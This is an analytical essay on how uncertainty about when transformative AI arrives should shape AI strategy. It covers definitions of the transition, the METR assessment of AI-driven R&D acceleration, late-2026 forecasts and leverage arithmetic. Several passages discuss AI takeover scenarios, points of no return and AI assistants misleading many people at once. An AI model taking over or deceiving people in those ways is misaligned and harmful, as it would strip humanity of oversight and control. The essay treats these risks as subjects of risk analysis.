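# Timing in AI strategy: how the period before transformative AI affects which actions matter

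## The period before transformative AI and what ends it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes civilisation on a large scale, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. Several companies are trying to build it, and nobody knows when they will succeed. People who want the change to go well therefore have to decide what to do beforehand without knowing how much time they have. AI strategy is the study of such decisions, and timing affects almost all of them. A law that takes six years to pass may be very useful if transformative AI is ten years away, but of little use if it is three years away. The same is true of a new institution or a doctorate. Each person's plans therefore depend on their arrival distribution, which is the set of probabilities they give to the possible dates.

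Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as people across most cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Both terms describe what a system can do, whereas "transformative" describes its effect on the world. A highly capable system changes very little if nobody deploys it, and a system with large gaps in its abilities might still put half the workforce out of work. AGI is a loose term, and people argue more about whether it is already here as AI gets closer to it. In *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) suggests that anyone who expects AGI to bring a phase change should instead name the milestone that would trigger the change and explain why. The first candidate on her list is full automation of AI research.

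Automation of AI research is the stage at which AI systems do most or all of the work of building better AI. It gets so much attention because of a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research and faster research yields better AI sooner. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University, describes how AI research could become fully automated. AI helps with a growing share of the work, at first mostly engineering such as writing experiment code and fixing bugs. It then takes on tasks that researchers had kept for themselves, and eventually it runs the whole process. If no lasting bottleneck appears, the result could be an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems make very rapid progress by improving AI. The computer scientist I. J. Good predicted one in 1964. Takeoff speed is how fast capabilities rise once AI does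 much of the research, and guesses range from months to decades.

The pre-transition period is the time before AI begins to transform the world, when people still do most of the thinking and deciding. In the transition phase that follows, AI transforms research, the economy and institutions, and the phase ends when the new order has settled. "Pre-transition" is not a standard term. Some writers refer to the early period and others to the time before AGI, and they define its end differently. The choice of endpoint matters because work that is well timed by one definition can be years late by another.

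### Four places to draw the line

Full automation of AI research is the boundary with the clearest mechanism, because human researchers may no longer limit the pace of progress after that point. Toner and colleagues expect rising automation to weaken human understanding and control of the research, and to shorten the time people have to respond to each new capability. Both effects would be strongest once AI systems run all of the research. Many authors call the short period between the automation of AI research and superintelligence "crunch time".

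Outsiders might not know when this boundary has been crossed. Toner and colleagues warn that an enormous acceleration could happen in secret inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside it. Automation is also gradual, so people will probably disagree about when it counts as "full". By the time of the workshop in July 2025, leading companies were already using their newest models for AI research, often before releasing them.

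Another approach sets the threshold at civilisational change, meaning dramatic change in the world at large rather than in the laboratory. AI crosses this threshold when, for instance, it could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. This threshold is useful for planning. Every action has a lead time, the interval between starting it and its having an effect, and most plans need to take effect before upheaval on this scale, which would disrupt any that matured later.

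These examples are not equivalent, though. An AI that could take over might exist for years while employment stays normal and people argue about whether it could. A measurable test, such as the year in which AI can do 99% of today's fully remote jobs, would reduce the arguing. But a planner who adopts that test must also forecast how that year relates to the deadline for making AI safe. The date may also depend on the last 1% of jobs, which society might reserve for humans for reasons of legal responsibility unrelated to the danger. The vaguer threshold, when AI could take over, seems better for planning.

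The boundary can also depend on who is able to think the problem through. Strategic research covers forecasts of where AI is heading, analysis of the dangers, and work on which institutions need to change. On this approach the early period ends a month or two after humanity's capacity for such research reaches 100 times today's, the extra weeks being the time that new capacity needs to produce anything. A rough guess from 2026 puts this about five years away, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years. A factor of 100 is between six and seven doublings, so five years would mean capacity doubling about every nine months. The short end of the range would mean doubling every twelve weeks or so, and the long end every 27 months. (Growth may well come in a jump instead.)

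So large a multiple matters because it is a reason for deferral, which means leaving a question until AI systems or better-informed people can answer it with less effort. Once a hundred times as much effort is available, a year of one person's work today adds little by comparison, unless someone needed the answer sooner.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, ends the period at the point of no return, the day when people trying to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it much. This could come years before any of the usual milestones. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a superhuman system is still confined to its developer's machines, but nobody knows how to align it, rivals will soon build their own, and there is no time to persuade them of the danger. In another, fairly narrow AI systems make so much money that political opposition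 blocks any slowdown. In a third, AI is unimpressive at everything except persuasion, but persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that no government can take the risk seriously.

Kokotajlo adds that people might lose influence over AI gradually, over several years, and that this loss may already have begun. If so, the "point" of no return is the period when influence falls fastest. Its timing also depends on the actor, since a head of government may keep influence over AI long after an academic has lost hers.

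The point of no return is the date a planner would most like to know, but it is the hardest to observe, and people might recognise it only years afterwards. The hundredfold increase in research capacity would be easier to notice, but it marks when help arrives, which could be before or after the point at which help stops mattering. If help arrives while people still have influence, much of the work can wait until then. Otherwise, it is a mistake to defer the questions that bear on keeping that influence, even if they would later take little effort to answer.

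### Strategic research automated late, and automated early

In a hypothetical example, the rate of technological progress doubles in year 4 and AI systems take over all AI research in year 6. Those dates stay fixed, and only the date when strategic research reaches 100 times its present capacity varies.

| | Late case | Early case |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic research reaches 100 times today's capacity | Year 7 | Year 2 |
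| Rate of technological progress doubles | Year 4 | Year 4 |
| AI systems do all AI research | Year 6 | Year 6 |
| "Early" period, by the capacity marker | About seven years, with both upheavals inside it | About two years, with both upheavals after it |

Strategic research might lag so far behind partly because it is hard to check. Code can be tested within minutes, while a forecast of how parliaments will respond to mass unemployment may take years to prove right or wrong. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology), that AI is still much better at tasks with verifiable answers than at tasks without them. If that gap persists, AI could transform engineering well before it gives good strategic advice.

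In the late case, the "early" period is therefore turbulent. By year 5, technology is advancing twice as fast as before, many people may have lost their jobs, and those working out how to respond have little more help from AI than they have now. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes a similar scenario, the "turbocharged economy", in which AI drives growth across many sectors before any intelligence explosion. Governments may struggle to keep up with industry, and quite different groups may hold power by the time anyone can build AGI. Kokotajlo's point of no return could easily fall in year 5 or 6, before the hundredfold increase. Anyone planning for the late case has to think now about the politics of mass unemployment and about new weapons, because large-scale AI research will come too late to replace that work.

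The early case resembles a path that Forethought, a research organisation working on the transition to advanced AI, calls "epistemics first". On this path, AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate before the larger shocks. In the table, decision-makers get two years of far better analysis before technological progress doubles. Human researchers can leave most questions about years 4 to 6 to that later analysis and concentrate on the next two years, including whether to trust the new advice. Forethought worries that AI assistants could mislead many people at once. A hundredfold increase in analysis also won't bring a matching increase in the number of ministers willing to act on it.

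The years in the table could just as well be months. With a fast takeoff, strategic research might lag AI research by only half a year, and more could change in that half-year than in the decade before it. So the length of the early period in calendar time is a poor guide to how much will happen in it.

### Domains that change at different times

Counting a separate transition in each domain may be more accurate than treating the arrival of AI as roughly one event, as all four markers do. Each domain starts in a human period, when people clearly outperform AI. Next comes a cyborg period, when people and AI have different strengths and mixed teams beat either alone. Last comes an AI period, when human help adds nothing or does harm. Chess and go have passed through all three periods, while global supply chains have been in a cyborg period for decades. Some domains may never leave the human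 period, and others may go straight from the human period to the AI period.

On this view, each domain has up to two transitions, and the order in which domains change affects how later transitions unfold. If AI transforms human coordination before it transforms AI research, people might use fairly narrow systems to bargain over limits on the power of later ones. If it transforms AI research and the spread of ideas first, a new ideology might lead governments to nationalise the leading laboratories, or might present handing power to AI as a virtue. Specialists tend to see the change in their own field as the decisive one. A researcher who expects automated research to reshape politics may forget that automated persuasion could make some lines of research unpopular.

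A single pre-transition period is hard to define, so it makes sense to define when the period ends separately for each action. For someone drafting rules on AI in elections, the period that matters ends when AI transforms persuasion, while for someone working on techniques for controlling advanced systems, it ends when AI does that research better than people can.

In a cyborg period, teams of humans and AIs have more power than people had before and know more about what advanced AI looks like, so the most valuable work may happen then. Key decisions about deployment will probably be made then too. Someone who treats the pre-transition period as the only chance to act will rush some work that would go better a little later, when AI can help and people are still in charge. But nobody knows how long a cyborg period in AI research would last, and it could be brief.

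### The objection that there is no bounded transition

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor go further and doubt that there is a boundary at all. In their April 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology and the newsletter of the same name, they compare AI's importance to that of electricity and the Industrial Revolution, but they reject the idea that reaching a particular capability would bring sudden change.

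*AGI is not a milestone*, published by AI as Normal Technology in May 2025, compares AGI with the atomic bomb. Anyone could see that the Manhattan Project had reached its goal, and large consequences followed at once. It argues that neither would be true of AGI. OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", describes a state of the world, so nobody could confirm it by testing a system in a laboratory. For example, whether AI outperforms a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets AI run large experiments on people.

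This view rests on a claim about how technology spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages: new methods, products built on them, early adoption, and the adaptation of organisations, training and law, which is the slowest. When factories adopted electricity, owners first tried putting electric generators where their steam boilers had stood, which did not work. Narayanan says it took 40 years to learn to rearrange the whole factory around the assembly line. He expects adaptation to AI to take decades too, and said in July 2026 that it had not really started even in software engineering, where people have taken up AI unusually fast. The pair stress in their September 2025 guide to their position that they expect slow impacts even if AI capabilities advance rapidly.

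The argument most weakens the threshold of civilisational change. If half a dozen large industries reorganise over thirty years, each on its own schedule, no single year marks the transformation. The argument has less force against the threshold of a hundredfold increase in strategic research, which needs computers and competent users but no rebuilt factories. Acting on the results of that research would still involve the slow stages. Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that rising capability must produce a point of no return, because people decide how much power to give AI systems. Kokotajlo's examples partly answer this, since in two of them people lose influence through competition or money without any single decision to hand over power.

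History supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations change slowly, but past technologies are an imperfect guide to AI. Electricity could not redesign a factory or retrain its workers, whereas AI may be able to do some of that work itself. Narayanan himself says that their framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He doubts that this would have sudden effects outside the laboratory, since a new medicine would still need clinical trials that often take 10 to 15 years. He also treats self-improvement, humanlike AI, economic transformation and superintelligence as separate dimensions, none of which implies the others. Even so, he accepts that a discontinuity could overturn the framework, and his example is close to the automation of AI research.

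Forethought, writing mainly for people who think only about AGI, keeps the idea of before and after but replaces the single boundary with several. It argues that there will probably be a sequence of transformations, and that their order affects what is worth doing now. On the turbocharged-economy path, useful work includes building legal frameworks for AI agents of roughly human ability and protecting the balance of power among people. On the epistemics-first path, plans for ambitious coordination become more valuable, while plans that rely on today's ways of making collective decisions become less so. Forethought also describes a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI has modest effects until a breakthrough produces superintelligence in a world much like the present one. In that case, the priorities are preparing to automate safety research and perhaps arranging a coordinated slowdown,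 and most other problems can wait.

The silent path is the one where the period before transformative AI ends abruptly, and there is a case for planning only for that path. Few people and resources would already be devoted to the problem in that world, so each addition would help a lot (high neglectedness). An action might therefore have high leverage, meaning that it makes a large difference if AI arrives in that way. Forethought is not persuaded. It argues that technology rarely advances in large jumps, so systems short of AGI should already be able to change a great deal, and that people can adopt a technology quickly once it is good enough. Forethought also thinks that people today have an advantage in working on whichever transformation comes first, because only they can deal with it, while people in the future can deal with later ones.

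This is a fairly good reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. A planner needs only some changes that come early enough and matter enough to alter what follows, not a single date on which everything changes. The reply does assume that the transformations are distinct enough to put in order. If they all unfold together over several decades, there is no useful answer to which comes first. Forethought is also more confident that the order matters than about what the order will be.

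*AI is Not Normal Technology* responds directly to Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that gradual impacts don't show that AI is continuous with past technologies, because the impacts may be gradual only at first. Whether they stay gradual depends heavily on what happens when AI does most AI research. At the 2025 workshop, the participants with strong views on this split into two groups, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced systems and the other expecting slower progress and an early plateau. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the disagreement, because the two groups start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

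## When transformative AI is expected, and how uncertain that is

People who disagree about how AI research works also disagree about when transformative AI will arrive. Forecasters usually summarize an arrival distribution with one of three figures. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the year by which arrival is as likely as not. The 80% interval runs from the year by which arrival has a 10% chance to the year by which it has a 90% chance. Arrival distributions are lopsided because transformative AI cannot arrive before today but could take a very long time, so the median usually falls later than the mode and the interval extends far past both.

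In March 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Quoting "2028" alone is therefore misleading, and "2030" isn't much better, since most people hear it as "between 2029 and 2031". By US presidential term, he gave 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later.

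The best-known example of this confusion is the coverage of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario showing how superhuman AI might arrive. Many news outlets reported the title as a firm prediction. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

A more cautious distribution, also from March 2026, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three to 100 years away. It covers the arrival of AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Someone who holds it can truthfully say that the world might change within a few years and that the change will probably take more than a decade. Some public arguments about timelines are between people who hold much the same view but emphasize different parts of it.

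### The case for a broad distribution

In 2023, the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each gave a probability distribution for the year in which AI could do 99% of remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the distributions had similar shapes and overlapped considerably. By March 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later and Erdil's earlier. Surveys of thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 found even more spread, with 80% intervals running from years to centuries.

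There is an argument from this kind of disagreement to a broad distribution:

1. Capable, well-informed people disagree about the date by years or decades, and the evidence so far has not settled the matter.
2. These people are epistemic peers, which means that each is about as likely as the others to be right. They come from different fields, and nobody is well placed to judge all of their evidence and rules of thumb.
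3. When peers disagree, the other person is the one seeing more clearly about half the time. A narrow distribution gives that possibility very little weight.
4. Each person should therefore spread their probability across the range that their peers find credible.

The second premise is the easiest to dispute. Two people stop being peers on a question if one has a much better record of answering it, or has seen evidence that the other hasn't. And if their disagreement depends on one identifiable question, they can study that question instead of averaging their answers. Averaging may also count some opinions twice, because a published forecast may already include some deference to other forecasters.

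But the argument for a wide distribution doesn't depend entirely on treating forecasters as peers. Kokotajlo was a leading proponent of early arrival, and his interval in March was more than 20 years wide, so anyone with a narrow distribution that month was more confident than he was. The argument also doesn't determine the median, so new evidence can shift the whole distribution without narrowing it.

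### METR's assessment of Anthropic

New evidence came on 5 November 2026, when METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees spent 12 August to 29 October at the company. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

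The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into a single scale. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. News reports tended to drop the qualification about well-specified tasks. AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

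The estimate is sensitive to the method of analysis. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR suggests that the drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

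METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Outsiders can't verify much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Even METR, which saw that evidence, couldn't settle everything, since much of it had several plausible interpretations. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

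Doubling the rate of AI progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (She is employed by METR, but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.) Capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add up. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate *c* and algorithms used to improve at rate *a*, doubling the total rate requires algorithms to improve 2 + *c*/*a* times as fast as before. That factor is 3 if the two used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if compute contributed half as much as algorithms. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

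Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally and experiment compute stays on trend, progress rises with the square root of labour, so doubling progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, which raises Cotra's estimate of the labour needed to about ten times. That is like giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

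Before the assessment came out, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold speed-up of this kind very unlikely. Its author expected to shorten his timelines radically if he came to believe such a speed-up was real.

### The forecasts of November 2026

Several prominent forecasters published new dates within about three weeks. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, was first, posting *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) on 10 November. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave his views as a private citizen in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed both sets of predictions and added his own in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). Patel stated his own expectation in *Responding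 to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), and then hosted Kokotajlo and Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

| Forecaster | Date (2026) | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November | AI that a company would prefer, on its own, to the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
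| Christiano, to Patel | 16 November | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year |
| Mowshowitz | 18 November | Automated AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | 24 November | Superintelligence | Expected by 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, to Patel | 27 November | Intelligence explosion that takes AI past every human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, to Patel | 27 November | The same | 10–20% over three years |
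| Erdil, to Patel | 27 November | Full automation | Median 2040 |

The AI Futures Project and Christiano both assume in their forecasts that nobody deliberately slows AI development much. The forecasts are also for different events, so part of the spread between them comes from definitions.

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts the most. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three, gave only a 50% chance of an automated AI researcher before 2029. Three months later, the whole group thought an automated AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

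The group reads METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. (Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives about the same number: 2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74.) Even the most aggressive of its August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. It then estimated the arrival date in several ways:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", meaning its judgement about which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027.
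- Extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028.
- Extending Anthropic's chart of how many research tasks AI handles at each level of automation gives late 2027.
- Keeping only those runs of the group's own model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up gives a median of February 2027. Requiring the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May as well makes it later.

These dates agree fairly well, but most of the methods draw on data from one company over about a year, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks. When an observation has less than a 4% chance under a model, either the model or the observation could be wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly look for faults in their model, but METR's range goes down to 1.3, and a true figure near that end would require a much smaller revision.

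Christiano sees a path from automated research to AI systems that humans could not compete with or control. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and called for a pause. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported this as a point estimate, which makes it sound more precise than it was. Christiano also stressed that the timing is highly uncertain (Häggström, 2026, *Timelines are getting crazy short*).

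Patel's reasons are different. He thinks current systems are still worse than people at almost everything, and for a year and a half he has argued that they are less useful because they learn poorly. But AI research has measurable targets, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and better learning algorithms tend to help in many fields at once. He expects AI researchers to make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

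### What the sceptics reply

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind about what they imply. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the findings are evidence about automating AI research, not about the step from there to superintelligence. People with long timelines usually doubt that step because they expect a shortage of data from fields outside AI research to hold progress back, and nothing METR measured should change their minds.

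Patel responds to the worry about data by arguing that machine-learning researchers already produce most of the improvements in it. In a study, he and a Princeton student found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better architectures did, and that the data improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text. An automated researcher could do that work. His answer is reasonable for pretraining text, but less so for skills that people learn on the job over months, because those skills leave few records to filter.

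Tadepalli also thinks compute for experiments probably drove some of the acceleration. METR ruled out training compute as a cause, but that is separate from experiment compute. In Cotra's simple model, doubling experiment compute relative to trend would halve the extra labour needed, so researchers would need to be sped up by a factor of four and a half instead of nine.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance caused the acceleration at all. In a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, he points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, and then sped up by about the same factor. Each company's rate of improvement has doubled once, and the frontier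 as a whole is not moving at four times its old speed. So Anthropic may just have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the background to this argument, finding that progress sped up on three of four capability measures, apparently because of reasoning models.

This is a serious objection, and it fits the lower figure of 1.4 that METR gets when it includes all developers. METR accepts that other causes were probably at work in late 2025, but it attributes most of the present speed-up to AI, for reasons Anthropic redacted. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's index should keep climbing at its new, steady rate, whereas if AI is driving the acceleration and the effect compounds, the curve should steepen during 2027.

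Before METR published, Narayanan wrote about the same Anthropic chart that the AI Futures Project extrapolates. He argues that handing tasks to AI is not the same as automating a process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code. They ship products moderately faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much their users have gained. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify, leaving people the essential but hard-to-define work between those tasks. METR's evidence partly addresses his objection, because it concerns how fast the models are improving and not how many tasks people delegate. But it relies heavily on benchmarks, which consist of the well-specified tasks he would expect AI to do best on.

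Erdil says there isn't enough evidence to be highly confident that automation would lead to a software-only singularity. This is a feedback loop in which AI systems keep finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips, fast enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, is more worried than Erdil but also separates when AI research will be automated from what would follow. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he moves strongly towards expecting early automation but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards. If AI has already doubled the pace of progress by adding labour, then the strictest theories of compute bottlenecks are wrong. A bottleneck could still appear at three or five times the old pace, which Davidson always thought more plausible.

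### How recent forecasts have fared

Past forecasts offer some guide to which side to trust. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared predictions with 18 months of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

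In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% by September 2026. He blames his forecasting errors partly on doubt about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and partly on misreading benchmark curves, on which going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

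*AI 2027* has been fairly accurate by comparison, though progress has been slower than it predicted. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on its quantitative measures was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised that estimate to roughly 75% in July.

The record is a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress in *capabilities*, but it is weaker evidence about transformation. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. All these predictions also cover the same 18 months, so the many misses may reflect one big surprise, that the 2024 trend continued.

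### Whether the distribution should still be broad

The November evidence weakens the claim that all informed forecasters are equally reliable. Those who expected slow progress in capabilities have been less accurate recently, and people inside the companies have seen data that outsiders haven't. A forecaster who gave every expert equal weight in March should now give more weight to those who expected transformative AI to arrive early.

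But justifying a narrow distribution would take much more than that. Giving equal weight to Kokotajlo's and Erdil's views as of 27 November implies at least a 30% chance of an intelligence explosion within about three years. In the cautious distribution from March, transformative AI had about a 10% chance over the same span, although it is an easier event to reach. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, so at least a quarter of the combined probability for that event lies beyond 2040. Transformative AI could come before full automation, so its tail is probably somewhat thinner, but the 80% interval would still run from about 2027 to some time after 2040. Even the most confident member of the AI Futures Project leaves a 35% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything will not arrive before 2028.

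The evidence shifts the distribution much earlier but leaves it broad, and it may also change its shape. Superintelligence could follow within a year or two if the feedback loop is strong, but could take decades if it is weak. If someone is unsure which is true, their distribution might have a peak around 2028 and a long, low hump afterwards. Their median could then fall in the early 2030s, even though neither scenario makes those years especially likely, and a plan built around that one date would be poorly suited to both.

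## Leverage: how much an action matters if AI comes early or late

An arrival distribution gives the probability of each date, but not an action's leverage, or how much difference it would make if AI arrived then. The expected value of an action *a* is the sum, over all arrival dates *t*, of probability times leverage:

*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*t*) × *L*(*a*, *t*)

Suppose a book takes five years to write, publish and reach readers, and there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first and makes it useless. The book's expected value is then 80% of what it would otherwise be, so to beat a project that has its effect immediately, it must do more than 1.25 times as much good if AI arrives late. This assumes the quick project does the same amount of good whenever AI arrives. If the quick project would do three times as much good when AI arrives early, its expected value rises from 1 to 0.2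 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. To match that, the book must do 1.75 times as much good as the quick project if AI arrives late. With a 50% chance of early arrival, it must do four times as much.

People have paid far more attention to the probabilities than to the leverage. In *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?*, Kokotajlo (2020) asked other forum users for help because he and his colleagues were very unsure which considerations mattered most. A 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum listed many of them and leaned towards early arrival, though some draft readers disagreed. Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* covers much of the same ground and also leans early.

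### Reasons to plan for early arrival

If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the people already working on AI safety will have done most of the preparation. By one count, there were about 1,100 of them in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. If it arrives in 2040, governments, large companies and many newcomers will probably have joined them, so one more person will make less difference. This argument from neglectedness is probably the strongest reason to give early arrival extra weight. Delaney adds that people who take a near-term intelligence explosion seriously have outsized influence as long as most of the world doesn't. That advantage has probably shrunk since Christiano's public warning in November.

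However, neglect raises leverage only if extra work has time to take effect. If a company will have transformative AI within a year and distrusts rivals who are weeks behind, people outside its leadership and a few government offices may be able to do little. People already in the field might also be concentrating on early arrival, which would leave preparation for arrival in 2040 neglected. Very late arrival could be neglected if a long slump in AI makes today's warnings look foolish and the field shrinks.

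The 2023 post also makes the argument with numbers. A planner directs 500 people and thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in exactly 10 years or exactly 20. If it doesn't arrive in year 10, all 500 will spend the second decade preparing for year 20 anyway. So the planner has to devote the whole first decade to the early date to give the two dates equal effort.

Equal effort isn't obviously the right goal, but it maximises expected value if every doubling of effort adds the same benefit. On that assumption, a planner who thought the early date only 30% likely should still give it 60% of the first decade's effort. That share would be larger if the field were growing, because even more people would be available in the second decade. It would be smaller if some of the work were serial, with steps that must follow one another, because some preparation for year 20 couldn't wait until year 10.

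It's also easier to do useful work on scenarios where AI arrives early, because the circumstances are easier to predict. If AI transforms the world by 2028, the leading companies, the main techniques and the politicians in charge will probably be much the same as now. By 2035 there will have been two more US presidential elections, China may be making its own advanced chips, and some of today's leading companies may have gone bust. The main techniques may have changed too, since the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, is only about nine years old.

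But a situation that is easy to picture may still be hard to change. Delaney points out that anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to advocates of AI safety regulation has a reason to plan for AI arriving later, under a different government.

Another argument for preparing for early arrival is that people who do so and turn out to be wrong have time to change their plans, whereas people who wrongly prepare for late arrival do not. Much of the work for early arrival, such as developing methods for overseeing AI systems, is also useful if AI arrives late, while outreach to schoolchildren does almost nothing if AI arrives in two years.

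Switching also has drawbacks. Nobody can build a movement at the last minute, and people who predict imminent upheaval may be less credible in 2035 if it hasn't happened. Believing that AI will arrive early can even do harm if it persuades safety-minded people to join the race to build advanced AI in the hope of leading it.

### How the level of danger affects leverage

People who think a catastrophe from AI is unlikely overall often think most of the risk comes from unusually early arrival. Delaney suggests that in the typical catastrophe they imagine, AI might arrive at the 20th percentile of their distribution of arrival dates. If they mainly want to prevent catastrophe, they should plan for around that date. He calls this argument "firefighting".

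People who think catastrophe is very likely can reach the opposite conclusion. They reason that if humanity survives, it will probably be because AI came late, so they should prepare for late arrival. Delaney calls this "playing to your outs", a term from card games, where an out is a card that would still let a losing player win. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* recommends this attitude but warns against betting on one unlikely scheme. People need to find a real out before playing to it, and may need to spend most of their time looking.

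Both arguments can follow from the same simple model. Suppose safety work succeeds if its quality passes some unknown threshold, and uncertainty about the outcome follows a logistic curve. A given amount of extra work then raises the log-odds of success by a fixed amount, whatever the starting odds. The gain in probability is roughly that amount times *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting chance of success. This gain is largest when *p* is 50% and small when success or failure is nearly certain.

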